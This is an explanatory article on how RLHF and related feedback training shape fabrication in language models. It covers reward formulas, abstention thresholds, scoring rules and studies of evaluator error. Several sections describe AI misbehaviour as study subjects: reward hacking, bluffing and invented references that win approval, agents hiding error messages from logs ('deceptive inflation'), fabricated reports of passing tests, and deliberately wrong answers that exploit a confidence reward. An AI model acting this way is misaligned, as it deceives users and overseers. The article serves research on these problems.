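# Training language models on human or AI feedback to reduce fabrication: what the reward optimises and what it can miss

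## How feedback training works and how fabrication is measured

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, using probabilities learned from a very large body of writing. It sometimes produces false statements that read like fact, which researchers call hallucinations. Developers try to reduce them with feedback training, in which the model answers questions, an evaluator judges the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make answers like the approved ones more probable. The evaluator can be a person, a second model that predicts people's choices, a general-purpose AI model acting as judge, or a program that checks claims against sources. In every case, the training increases the evaluator's approval, but whether the model's statements also become truer depends on how closely approval follows truth.

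Language models make false statements even before feedback training begins. In the first stage of training, pretraining, the model learns only to imitate a body of text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically that this imitation leads to errors even when the text contains none. Facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, are the clearest case. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect the pretrained model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays.

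A pretrained model also tends to continue a question instead of answering it. In an example from Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Llama 3.1 405B received the start of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model supplied George W. Bush's name, then continued with fragments about a governor, an international convention and the calendar for 2009. Developers therefore first fine-tune the model on good answers written by people, then train it on feedback.

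### The training loop

Most later systems follow the procedure described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which OpenAI used to build InstructGPT. The team hired about 40 contractors as labellers, who first wrote answers for the fine-tuning stage, which covered about 13,000 prompts. In the next stage, which used about 33,000 prompts, labellers ranked between four and nine model answers to each prompt. The team used these rankings to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, higher for answers that the labellers would probably prefer.

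In the last stage, the model under training responded to about 31,000 prompts, and the reward model scored each response without labellers. Researchers call the model under training the policy because it assigns a probability to every possible answer. An algorithm adjusted the policy to make high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. Developers can then collect new comparisons of the updated policy's answers, retrain the reward model and use it to train the policy further.

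In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's outputs, while in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), an AI model does the comparing. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) reported that the two methods brought comparable improvements on three text-generation tasks and that people preferred their outputs at similar rates. These preferences don't establish which outputs were more accurate. The paper also tested a variant that used the AI judge's score directly in training, without a reward model, and it did better than the usual setup, which has one.

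When a question has a known correct answer, developers can use an outcome reward, such as 1 for a match and 0 for anything else. Lambert counts this kind of training, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, as the newest branch of post-training. Long answers have no single correct version to match, so developers can base a fact-checking reward on splitting the text into claims and checking each against sources.

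Comparing two answers is easier than putting a number on one, so RLHF needs a formula that turns comparisons into scores. The usual choice, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey, explain, is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / (exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here x is the prompt, and y₁ and y₂ are two answers to it. The reward r(x, y) is a number that scores the quality of answer y, which nobody observes directly. P is the probability that an evaluator prefers y₁ to y₂. The function exp raises e (about 2.718) to the given power, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) turns any difference in reward z into a probability between 0 and 1. P is 50% when the rewards are equal, 73% when the reward for y₁ is one point higher, and 88% when it is two points higher. Training the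 reward model means searching for the function r that makes the labellers' actual choices most probable.

This formula uses only the difference between two answers' rewards. Adding ten points to every answer's reward changes nothing, so the scale has no zero point that separates true answers from false ones. When both answers in a comparison are false, one is still marked as better. The comparison also doesn't record why the rater preferred that answer. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a dataset of human ratings, in which the question was who the president of South Africa is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking recent sources. The rater preferred the Ramaphosa answer, perhaps because it was right, used full sentences or was cautious. A reward model that learns from many such pairs may pick up any of these features.

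Once r exists, the algorithm looks for the policy with the highest value of the following objective, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, state in slightly different symbols:

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

- π is the policy, and π(y | x) is the probability that it gives answer y to prompt x.
- E is the average over prompts x from the training set and answers y that the policy samples.
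- r(x, y) is the reward for that answer.
- π₀ is the starting model, usually the fine-tuned one, which stays fixed.
- KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures drift from the starting model. It is the average, over the policy's own answers, of the logarithm of π(y | x)/π₀(y | x), and it equals zero when the two models assign identical probabilities.
- β is a positive number that sets the price of drift.

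Training maximises the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is needed because the reward model is accurate only for answers similar to those that labellers compared. As answers become less similar, the policy can learn to produce ones that score well for bad reasons, which is called reward hacking. The penalty limits this, but it holds the policy near the starting model whether or not that model was truthful.

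Rafailov and colleagues also show that the policy that maximises J gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Suppose the starting model is equally likely to answer a question with an invented date or with "I don't know", and the reward for the date is one point higher. With β at 0.5, the optimal policy gives the date e², or about 7.4, times as often as "I don't know". The formula has no separate term for whether an answer is true, so truth can affect the result only through r or through whatever accuracy the starting model already had.

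Three algorithms for pursuing this objective recur in the experiments. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which samples fresh outputs and removes the incentive to change the probability of any choice by more than a set fraction, such as 20%, in one round of updates. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples a group of answers to the same question (64 in that work) and reinforces those that score above the group's average. GRPO therefore does not need the second network that PPO trains to estimate the expected score. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, needs neither a separate reward model nor sampling during training. It trains the policy on stored pairs of answers to raise the probability of the preferred answer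 relative to the rejected one.

In GRPO's basic form, every token of an answer receives the same score. If a biography has nineteen true sentences and one about an invented prize, the update makes all twenty more likely or all twenty less likely. *DeepSeekMath* also tests a version that scores each step of a mathematical solution separately, which did better than a single score per answer.

### Correctness, approval and reward

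*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tests whether RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing to people. It separates three of the things people can mean when they call an answer "good". True correctness is whether the answer is right, as experts without a time limit would establish it. Human approval is whether an evaluator, typically one person in a hurry, accepts it as right. The training reward is the number that the algorithm increases. In RLHF this is usually the output of a reward model, because asking a person at every step would cost too much.

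Ouyang and colleagues found that their labellers agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, so human approval varied from person to person. Reward models trained on some labellers' choices predicted the other labellers' choices 69.6% of the time. These percentages measure agreement about which answer is better overall. People can disagree about that without disagreeing about any fact, so the percentages are not error rates for truth. The team also prioritised helpfulness to the user during training, and asked labellers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations.

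Careful expert labelling reduces errors in the reward but doesn't eliminate them. *DeepSeekMath* reports that about 20% of the annotations are wrong in PRM800K, a mathematics dataset carefully labelled by well-trained annotators, and that the training algorithms treat every reward as reliable.

An approval rate depends on both how many answers are correct and the false-approval rate, which is the share of wrong answers that an evaluator accepts as right. Suppose a policy answers 100 questions, 50 of them correctly, and an evaluator accepts every correct answer and 40% of the wrong ones. Approval is then 70%. If training changes the wrong answers so that the evaluator accepts 60% of them, approval rises to 80%. Judged by approval alone, the policy has improved, but it still answers only 50 questions correctly.

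### Names for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading openly available model, for Adam Kalai's birthday, and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The correct date is in autumn. The table uses the same question to define terms, with answers invented for illustration.

| Term | Meaning | Example answer |
|---|---|---|
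| Hallucination | A plausible but false or unsupported statement presented as fact | "3 July" |
| Fabrication | A hallucination that invents a specific thing, such as a name, quotation, reference or completed action | "3 July, according to his interview in the alumni magazine", when no such interview exists |
| Honest error | A false statement that agrees with what the model internally represents as true | "3 July", from a model that learned this date from a mistaken web page |
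| Lie | A false statement that conflicts with what the model internally represents as true | "3 July", from a model that internally represents the autumn date |
| Abstention | Declining to answer | "I don't know" |
| Calibration | Agreement between stated confidence and how often the statements are right | "Possibly 3 July, but I am less than 1% sure", from a model whose answers at that confidence are right less than 1% of the time |

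Hallucination and fabrication are properties of the text, and anyone with the right sources can check for them. Whether a false statement is an honest error or a lie also depends on the model's internal state, so the same words, "3 July", can be either. Ouyang and colleagues wanted their models to be honest but measured truthfulness instead, because they could not infer what a model "believes". A model may also have no date represented internally and produce one anyway, which is neither an honest error nor a lie. Kalai and colleagues compare this to a student bluffing in a written exam. If the model gives three different dates in three attempts, that looks more like guessing than a firmly stored mistake.

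Definitions of hallucination differ on borderline cases. Some researchers count any statement that the prompt or the training data doesn't support, which would include a birthday the model guessed correctly. Kalai and colleagues define hallucinations as plausible falsehoods, which would exclude that guess. On tasks such as summarising a document, Ouyang and colleagues counted information that was absent from the input.

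Unlike the other terms, calibration is a property of many answers taken together. A model that states 60% confidence in every answer and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its stated confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

### Counting errors

Suppose two models face the same 100 questions. Model A answers 60 correctly and 40 wrongly. Model B answers 50 correctly and 10 wrongly, and abstains on 40.

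| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (right answers out of all questions) | 60/100 = 60% | 50/100 = 50% |
| Wrong answers per question | 40/100 = 40% | 10/100 = 10% |
| Precision (right answers out of attempted questions) | 60/100 = 60% | 50/60 ≈ 83% |
| Wrong answers out of questions not answered correctly | 40/40 = 100% | 10/50 = 20% |

B does better than A on every measure except accuracy. The two could even be the same model with and without abstention. If B guessed on its 40 open questions and got 10 of them right, it would finish with 60 right and 40 wrong, the same as A. Its accuracy would rise by ten points, but it would give four times as many false answers. Kalai and colleagues argue more generally that when a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer or an "I don't know" earns nothing, a model that guesses when unsure outscores an otherwise identical model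 that abstains, and that most of the benchmarks developers use to compare models are scored this way.

Which model is better depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If each wrong answer loses a third of a point, A and B tie at about 46.7. With a larger penalty, B scores higher.

The measures that favour B also have defects. A model that answers one question correctly and abstains on the other 99 has 100% precision and no wrong answers, but is nearly useless. A model with 90 right answers, 10 wrong ones and no abstentions gives as many false answers as B and 40 more right ones, yet its wrong answers make up 100% of the questions it did not answer correctly, against B's 20%. That percentage describes what a model does when it lacks the right answer, while wrong answers as a share of all questions measure how often a user meets a falsehood. Either figure could naturally be called a "hallucination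 rate", so readers need to know the denominator to interpret a published rate.

A long answer can contain dozens of claims, so it needs a different kind of measure. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, use VeriScore, which extracts the claims, searches the web for evidence and checks each claim against it. Precision, P, is the share of claims that the evidence supports. R, which is capped at 1, is the number of supported claims divided by K, the number of correct claims expected in an answer of that kind. The score is 2PR/(P + R), or zero if no claim is supported.

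When K is 20, an answer with 25 claims, 20 of them supported, has P = 0.8 and R = 1 and scores 0.89. An answer with four claims, all supported, has P = 1 and R = 0.2 and scores only 0.33, even though the first answer has five unsupported claims. The measure rewards informativeness for good reasons, but it penalises abstention heavily. In tests by Luo and colleagues, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, averaged 65.6 over five test sets, and 30.2 with an abstention method added. We cannot tell from this drop whether the abstaining version made more or fewer false claims, because a bare "I don't know" scores zero, the same as an answer in which every claim is unsupported.

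## Theory: which answers a reward makes it worthwhile to give

Developers could try to turn a pretrained model into a question-answering system just by training it to imitate good answers that people wrote. In a talk at Berkeley in April 2023, John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder and lead author of the PPO paper, argued that this teaches a model to make things up. In one of his examples, reported by the technology news site The Decoder, the training set pairs the question "What was the name of the spin-off movie about Han Solo?" with the answer "Solo". If the pretraining text contained that fact, the model learns to state something it has already stored. If it did not, the model learns to answer such questions even when it has not stored the answer, although the training example is correct.

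The people who write the training answers cannot tell which of these is happening, because nobody has a list of what the model knows. *Behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, a post on the Alignment Forum, predicts that a model will be overconfident if it imitates someone who knows more than it does, and underconfident if it imitates someone who knows less.

Reinforcement works differently because the model produces its own answers and receives a score for each. Goldberg (2023), expanding on Schulman's argument, points out that made-up answers are usually wrong, so they score badly in the long run, while answers drawn from the model's stored knowledge are usually right and score well. A model that answers when it knows and abstains when it doesn't will therefore collect more reward than one that always answers. No one has to find out beforehand which facts the model has stored. Goldberg limits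 the argument to questions that the model must answer from memory. When the task is to summarise a document, imitation does not have this problem, because the model sees the same text as the person writing the example.

The argument depends on four assumptions. First, the model must have some internal signal that separates what it knows from what it doesn't. Schulman thought language models had one, at least for simple questions. Second, the model must occasionally say "I don't know" before reinforcement begins, since an algorithm cannot reinforce an answer that never appears. Goldberg suggests teaching some abstentions by imitation first. Third, the reward for abstaining must lie between the rewards for a right answer and a wrong one, which Goldberg says "is not easy to get right". Fourth, the evaluator must give made-up answers low scores. Schulman had doubts about this last assumption.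 He said that labellers often lack the information to check a claim, and that RLHF relies on their approval, which follows "what's convincing, what sounds right".

### Imitation can also teach abstention

Developers can estimate what a model knows, so Goldberg's conclusion that they "must use RL" for questions of this kind is too strong. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, made such an estimate for Llama 2 7B, a small open model, on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with short answers. They sampled twelve answers to each question from the pretrained model and counted the wrong ones, treating a higher count as a sign that the question was less familiar to the model.

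They then fine-tuned three copies of the model by imitation. The first was trained on the correct answer to every question. It answered most familiar test questions correctly, but gave more wrong answers as the questions became less familiar. The second was trained to answer "I don't know" to every unfamiliar question, and it abstained more often as the test questions became less familiar. The third was trained on just as many "I don't know" answers, but these were assigned to questions regardless of familiarity. It abstained at the same rate on familiar and unfamiliar test questions, so the number of abstentions in the training data could not explain the second copy's behaviour.

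Kang and colleagues explain this with what they call an intelligent "blind guess". When a model has stored nothing useful about a question, it cannot learn the right answer in a way that carries over to other questions. It can still learn what kind of response does best on average across the unfamiliar questions in its training set. In imitation, that response resembles the training set's answers to those questions, and in reinforcement it is whichever response gets the highest average reward on them. With reinforcement, developers do not have to test which questions the model can answer, but how the model learns to respond to unfamiliar ones then depends on the reward.

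### When guessing pays

Let p be the probability that the model's best answer to a question is right. Suppose the reward is c for a right answer, w for a wrong one and b for abstaining, with c greater than w. Answering earns p·c + (1 − p)·w on average. This is more than b when

p > (b − w)/(c − w)

The right-hand side is a confidence threshold. Above it, answering earns more than abstaining, and below it, abstaining earns more.

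The usual benchmark scoring, with 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, sets the threshold at zero. A guess with a 1% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.01, while "I don't know" scores 0, and the two tie only if the guess has no chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response under such scoring, whatever a test-taker believes about the correct answer. Because the proof doesn't depend on how the model works, it also covers models that can search the web. When a search finds nothing useful, guessing still has the higher expected score.

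Subtracting points for errors raises the threshold. If a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points and an abstention scores zero, the formula gives a threshold of exactly t. Thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90% therefore need penalties of 1, 3 and 9 points (the 2025 paper misprints the 3 as 2). With a penalty of 3, the expected score for answering is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points at 80% confidence and 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 points at 70%, so the model should answer in the first case and abstain in the second. Developers can create the same incentive without negative scores by giving t points for an abstention and nothing for an error.

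Kalai and colleagues propose writing the penalty into the question, because the right threshold depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), compares a made-up acronym, which does little harm, with a made-up capacity limit for a lift. If the question states the penalty, the same model can guess freely in a quiz and abstain when errors are serious. Otherwise, the model must use a single level of caution, and no level is best for every penalty.

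### From test scores to training rewards

The proof by Kalai and colleagues concerns how benchmarks score models, but in their abstract they claim more broadly that both "training and evaluation procedures reward guessing". Santosh Vempala, one of Kalai's co-authors, said in a later talk that post-training penalises "I don't know" as heavily as errors. That depends on the reward a developer uses, so the claim about training needs its own support.

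Benchmarks can affect training indirectly. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined give no credit for abstaining. Developers use such scores when they choose data, architectures and algorithms, so they may discard changes that make a model more cautious. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answers almost every question and gets more than three quarters wrong, while GPT-5-mini abstains often and makes far fewer errors. In the 2026 version of their paper, Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple precaution on four leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered twice and abstained if it judged its two answers inconsistent. This reduced both errors and accuracy for all four models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

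Training with an outcome reward encourages guessing more directly. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, describe this reward as a standard choice for training reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. "I don't know" does not match the known answer, so it scores 0, the same as a wrong answer. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes the incentive to guess as a key limitation of this kind of training.

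This can happen in a single GRPO update. Suppose the policy gives 64 answers to one question, of which 60 are abstentions, three are wrong guesses and one is a lucky right guess. The right guess earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, so the group's average is 1/64. The right guess scores above the average and becomes more probable, while the abstentions and wrong guesses all fall below it by the same small amount. If all four guesses had been wrong, every answer would have scored 0 and the update would have favoured none of them. An abstention can never score above the group's average, so this reward can reinforce guessing but not abstaining.

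Experiments by Kang and colleagues provide evidence that training has the effect this arithmetic implies. They trained Llama 2 7B with PPO on TriviaQA and on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam to which they added a fifth option for abstaining. In one condition, a right answer scored 2 points, and a wrong answer or an abstention scored −3. These are the benchmark scores of 1, 0 and 0 multiplied by five and reduced by three, so the threshold is again zero. In the other condition, abstaining scored 0, which puts the threshold at 60%. A random guess among four options has a 25% chance of being right and averages −1.75 points, which is better than −3 but worse than 0. As the questions became less familiar, the model trained with the first reward guessed more often, while the one trained with the second abstained more often. The experiments covered only one small model and short answers, but the conditions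 differed only in the reward.

The incentive to guess is less certain under RLHF, because a person comparing two answers can prefer "I don't know" to a confident mistake. Whether RLHF encourages guessing depends on how often people have that preference and how often they notice the mistake.

### Rewarding honest confidence

A model can also state its confidence in an answer, such as 30%, which tells the reader more than the answer alone or "I don't know". This is useful only if the model reports its confidence honestly, and some rewards make that the best strategy. Statisticians call a rule for scoring stated probabilities proper if a forecaster does best, on average, by stating the true probability.

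The Brier score is the simplest example. If the model states confidence q, it loses (q − 1)² when its answer is right and q² when its answer is wrong. Damani and colleagues subtract this penalty from the usual reward for correctness. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes out the result: a right answer earns 1 − (q − 1)² and a wrong one earns −q². If the answer has probability p of being right, the average reward is

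p·[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)·q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero when q equals p and reduces the reward otherwise, so the best confidence to state is p. The reward is then p², which is larger for answers that are more likely to be right, so the model also does best by giving its most probable answer. The table shows the average reward for an answer with a 30% chance of being right.

| Stated confidence | Reward for correctness only | Correctness minus Brier penalty |
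|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.30 | −0.40 |
| 60% | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| 30% | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| 0% | 0.30 | 0.00 |

When the reward depends only on correctness, a model loses nothing by misstating its confidence. With the Brier penalty, claiming certainty earns the lowest reward in the table. But this reward doesn't teach a model to withhold answers, because an answer with even a 5% chance of being right still earns slightly more than zero on average if the model reports 5% confidence. The best policy is therefore to give a guess and label it as one.

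A proper scoring rule can still be unsafe to combine with a reward for correctness. The logarithmic score, which is proper, penalises a model that states confidence q by −log q when its answer is right and by −log(1 − q) when its answer is wrong, and these penalties have no upper limit. A model can avoid them by giving an answer that it knows is wrong and stating 0% confidence, which earns zero. An honest answer with a 50% chance of being right earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, using natural logarithms, so the deliberate error earns more. An honest answer earns more only when it has at least about a 65% chance of being right.

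*The Hitchhiker's Guide* says that the Brier score rules out this exploit because its penalty is bounded. The size of the penalty relative to the reward for correctness also matters. If a developer doubled the Brier penalty, an honest answer with probability p of being correct would earn 2p² − p on average. This is negative when p is below one half, so the deliberate error would again earn more. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) extends the theory to rewards for correctness that vary with stated confidence, and reports that models exploited confidence rewards on practical datasets.

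### When the evaluator makes mistakes

The calculations so far assume that the evaluator recognises every wrong answer. Suppose instead that it approves a confident right answer with probability a, and a confident wrong answer with probability f, the false-approval rate. It approves a hedge, such as "I'm not sure", with probability h. If approval earns 1 point, these probabilities are the average rewards for a right answer, a wrong answer and an abstention. Substituting them into the threshold formula shows that a confident answer pays when

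p > (h − f)/(a − f)

where a is greater than f. The table uses an evaluator that approves 95% of confident right answers.

| False-approval rate f | Threshold if it approves 70% of hedges | Threshold if it approves 40% of hedges |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.71 | 0.35 |
| 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| 0.50 | 0.44 | none: bluffing always pays |
| 0.60 | 0.29 | none: bluffing always pays |
| 0.80 | none: bluffing always pays | none: bluffing always pays |

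An evaluator that catches 90% of confident errors and approves 70% of hedges makes it worthwhile to answer only above 71% confidence. If the same evaluator catches only 40% of errors, the threshold falls to 29%, and a policy that maximises approval will assert many things that are more likely false than true. If the evaluator approves confident errors more often than hedges (f > h), even an answer with no chance of being right earns more approval than a hedge. Approving fewer hedges has a similar effect to missing errors, so an evaluator that catches 90% of errors but approves only 40% of hedges also rewards answers that are probably wrong. If the evaluator approves hedges more often than correct answers (h > a), hedging always earns more approval, and the policy will hedge even at 100% confidence.

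All of this can happen even when the evaluator prefers right answers to wrong ones, as it does in every row of the table. A developer who checked only for that preference would find nothing wrong.

The false-approval rate also depends on how the policy writes. Imagine that an evaluator approves 10% of plainly stated errors but 60% of errors that come with an invented reference. A policy that learns to invent references lowers its threshold for answering from 71% to 29%, even though the evaluator has not changed. A false-approval rate measured before training may therefore underestimate the rate afterwards. Wen and colleagues designed their RLHF experiments to look for this effect in human evaluators.

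Proper scoring rules cannot correct the evaluator's mistakes. If a fallible evaluator decides which answers count as right, a model maximises its expected reward by stating the probability that the evaluator will approve its answer. This probability is a·p + f·(1 − p), where p is the probability that the answer is right, a is the probability that the evaluator approves a right answer, and f is the probability that it approves a wrong one. For an answer with a 30% chance of being right, the best confidence to state is about 36% when f is 0.10 and about 71% when f is 0.60. A policy that stated 71% for such answers would look perfectly calibrated to the evaluator.

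Reward models can fail in this way on the questions where a policy is most likely to guess. Kang and colleagues trained reward models to predict whether an answer was correct, and varied only the unfamiliar examples in the training data. When those examples were all correct answers, the reward model tended to approve any answer to an unfamiliar question, right or wrong. When they were all incorrect, it tended to reject any answer. In both cases, a and f get closer together as questions become less familiar. The policy then learns to bluff on unfamiliar questions if both values are above h, and to hedge if both are below it. Kang and colleagues found overestimated rewards more harmful than underestimated ones.

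### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

An evaluator can also be wrong because they see only some of the evidence. When an AI system installs software or searches the web, the user does not see much of its work. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) presents a mathematical model of RLHF under these conditions. The policy produces a sequence of events with some true value to the human. The human sees only part of each sequence, such as a log file, forms a belief about what probably happened, and prefers the sequence with the higher expected value under that belief. Standard RLHF treats these choices as judgements of the events themselves, so it trains the policy to maximise how good the results look to the human.

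For each policy, Lang and colleagues define two average errors. The overestimation error, E⁺, measures by how much the results look better than they are, and the underestimation error, E⁻, by how much they look worse. If J is the true average value of a policy and J_obs is its apparent value, then

J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻

Lang and colleagues then compare the policy with the highest apparent value to one with the highest true value, in cases where neither is best by both standards. The first has a higher J_obs and a lower J, so its E⁺ − E⁻ must be larger, through a higher E⁺, a lower E⁻, or both. They call a rise in E⁺ with higher apparent value *deceptive inflation*, or making results look better than they are. They call a fall in E⁻ with lower true value *overjustification*, or giving up too much to show that the work was good.

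Their examples involve an AI agent that installs software while a human reads the log. In the first, the agent can add a command that suppresses error messages. If the log doesn't mention the package, the agent might never have tried to install it, or the installation might have failed and the agent hid the error. If the human considers hiding unlikely, a silent log looks better than an honest error message, and RLHF teaches the agent to hide errors. In the second example, a successful installation leaves no message by default, but the agent can turn on detailed logging that the human would rather not read. A human who suspects that silence means the agent skipped the work will reward the detailed log, even though a silent success would have been better. In both examples, the behaviour that RLHF rewards depends on how the human interprets missing evidence.

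In small simulations with an artificial human, the agent's behaviour in the first example switched at exactly the level of suspicion the theory predicted. In the second example, its behaviour matched the prediction in all but four cases.

"Deceptive" here refers only to the human's errors and the policy's apparent value, and does not require the agent to intend anything. The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same observations, that the algorithm has unlimited comparisons, and that the human's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula applied to expected value. Lang and colleagues consider the last assumption optimistic because real people are less consistent. The same reasoning applies to DPO, which learns from the same comparisons. The problem would disappear if the human knew exactly how the policy behaves and reasoned perfectly from that knowledge, but Lang and colleagues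 consider this unrealistic.

Collecting more comparisons does not necessarily help. In the first example, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so the human's choices cannot be used to infer how much they object to the suppression. Lang and colleagues also tested a version of RLHF that used an exact description of what the human believes on seeing each log. In four test cases, standard RLHF never found the best policy, while the modified version found it in three, though they attribute one of those successes to luck. In practice, nobody knows a labeller's beliefs in the detail this version requires.

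Lang and colleagues assume that the human's evidence comes from the environment, as a log does. They set aside cases in which the AI itself reports what it did, which is an important omission for chatbots. They give the example of a system that manages someone's assets and says they are growing when they are not. A fabricated "I ran the tests and they passed" is another such case. Such self-reports seem likely to make the problem worse, because a policy can change its own report more easily than it can change a log.

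### The limits of the calculations

The formulas give the policy's best response to given values of a, f and h, but those values have to be measured on real evaluators. They probably differ between a person with three minutes, an AI judge and a program that searches the web, and between easy and obscure questions. Small differences can matter a great deal. In the table above, an evaluator that approves 40% of hedges gives a threshold of 15% when f is 0.30, and no threshold once f passes 0.40. In RLHF, the policy is also trained on the scores of a reward model that only approximates the evaluator, which adds further errors. Schulman (2023), in *Proxy objectives in reinforcement learning from human feedback*, treats RLHF as a series of stand-ins for what developers really want, and any one of them can take the trained model further from that aim.

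The formulas also do not show that training will find the policy with the highest reward, because the penalty for drifting from the starting model can outweigh a weak incentive. Suppose a guess has a 10% chance of being right, a correct answer scores 1, and a wrong answer or an abstention scores 0. Guessing is then worth 0.1 points more than abstaining. If the policy cannot tell such questions apart, the formula from Rafailov and colleagues implies that the best policy multiplies the starting odds of guessing by 1.22 when β is 0.5, and by 7.4 when β is 0.05. The same incentive could therefore have a barely visible effect in one training run and a large effect in another.

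Which answers are worth giving also depends on whether the policy can tell which questions it is likely to get right. Suppose a policy would be right 90% of the time on half of its questions and 10% of the time on the rest. If it can tell the two halves apart, a threshold of 60% leads it to answer the first half and abstain on the second. If it cannot, it can only estimate a 50% chance of being right on each question, so it does best to abstain on all of them. With a threshold of 40%, a policy that cannot tell the halves apart would answer every question and be wrong half the time.

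## What evaluators approve when nothing is being trained

Whether bluffing brings more reward than hedging depends on how often an evaluator approves right answers, wrong answers and hedges. Researchers can study this without training a policy. They take answers they have checked for accuracy, vary the tone or stated confidence, and see whether the evaluator's judgements change. The method works for people, reward models and AI judges.

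### Confident wording and factual errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether people miss more factual errors in text that sounds confident. They had five language models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. In hidden instructions, they told the models to write some responses cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, and others authoritatively, as if very knowledgeable. Crowdworkers then checked 1,500 responses for seven kinds of error, including factual ones.

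The crowdworkers had instructions to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. The paper mentions no time limit, but the workers earned £0.60 per pair of responses and a median of more than £13 an hour, which implies that a typical pair took less than three minutes.

The hidden instructions could also change how many errors the models made, so Hosking and colleagues checked 300 responses themselves. The table shows the percentage of responses with a factual error, leaving out refusals. The last column is calculated from the other two.

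| Hidden instruction | Errors found by crowdworkers | Errors found by the researchers | Share of errors the crowdworkers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write cautiously | 7.1% | 12.5% | at least 43% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | at least 79% |
| Write authoritatively | 2.2% | 24.6% | at least 91% |

The last column is accurate only if every response the crowdworkers marked contained an error. If some did not, the crowdworkers missed even more errors. Authoritative responses contained factual errors about twice as often as cautious ones, but the crowdworkers reported errors in them less than a third as often.

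The exact percentages are uncertain. The 300 checked responses were spread over five kinds of instruction, so each row is based on about 60, and one response changes the researchers' figure by nearly two points. The researchers also knew what they were testing. Cautious responses tended to be shorter and make fewer claims, which may have made their errors easier to find. Because the study used the most common verdict among about four people, an error that only one person noticed usually did not count.

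Even the errors that people notice may lower a model's ratings only a little. In a separate experiment with 900 responses, one group of crowdworkers marked errors and another rated overall quality from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the rating most, and factual errors lowered it much less. Training on these ratings would therefore penalise a policy more for declining to answer than for making a factual error that crowdworkers could see.

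The quality ratings also rose with assertiveness (correlation 0.68). This could mean that people reward a confident tone, or that better responses sound more confident. Some evidence suggests that people do not judge accuracy separately from their general impression of a response. When Hosking and colleagues showed crowdworkers a response that belonged to a different prompt, they marked it as less factual, although being off topic does not make a statement false.

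### Expressions of doubt

Hedges also affect whether people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) showed 25 participants in the United States 106 questions about countries' capitals, chosen so that few people would know the answers. Participants saw only the opening words of an AI system's response, such as "I'm sure it's", and decided whether to rely on the answer or look it up later. They relied on 89% of the responses that expressed certainty, 9.5% of those that expressed doubt, and 86% of those that expressed neither.

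A plain statement therefore had almost the same effect as "I'm sure". A model can be believed without claiming certainty, and an unhedged hallucination will look like a confident answer. But people can approve of an answer without relying on it. Someone who looks up an answer after reading "I'm not sure" has reacted sensibly, and may well be glad of the warning.

Zhou and colleagues counted hedges and expressions of certainty in four datasets of comparisons that developers had used to train an open reward model. Hedges appeared in 4.47% of the preferred texts and 5.02% of the rejected ones. Expressions of certainty appeared in 2.72% of the preferred texts and 2.95% of the rejected ones. In direct comparisons, evaluators chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones.

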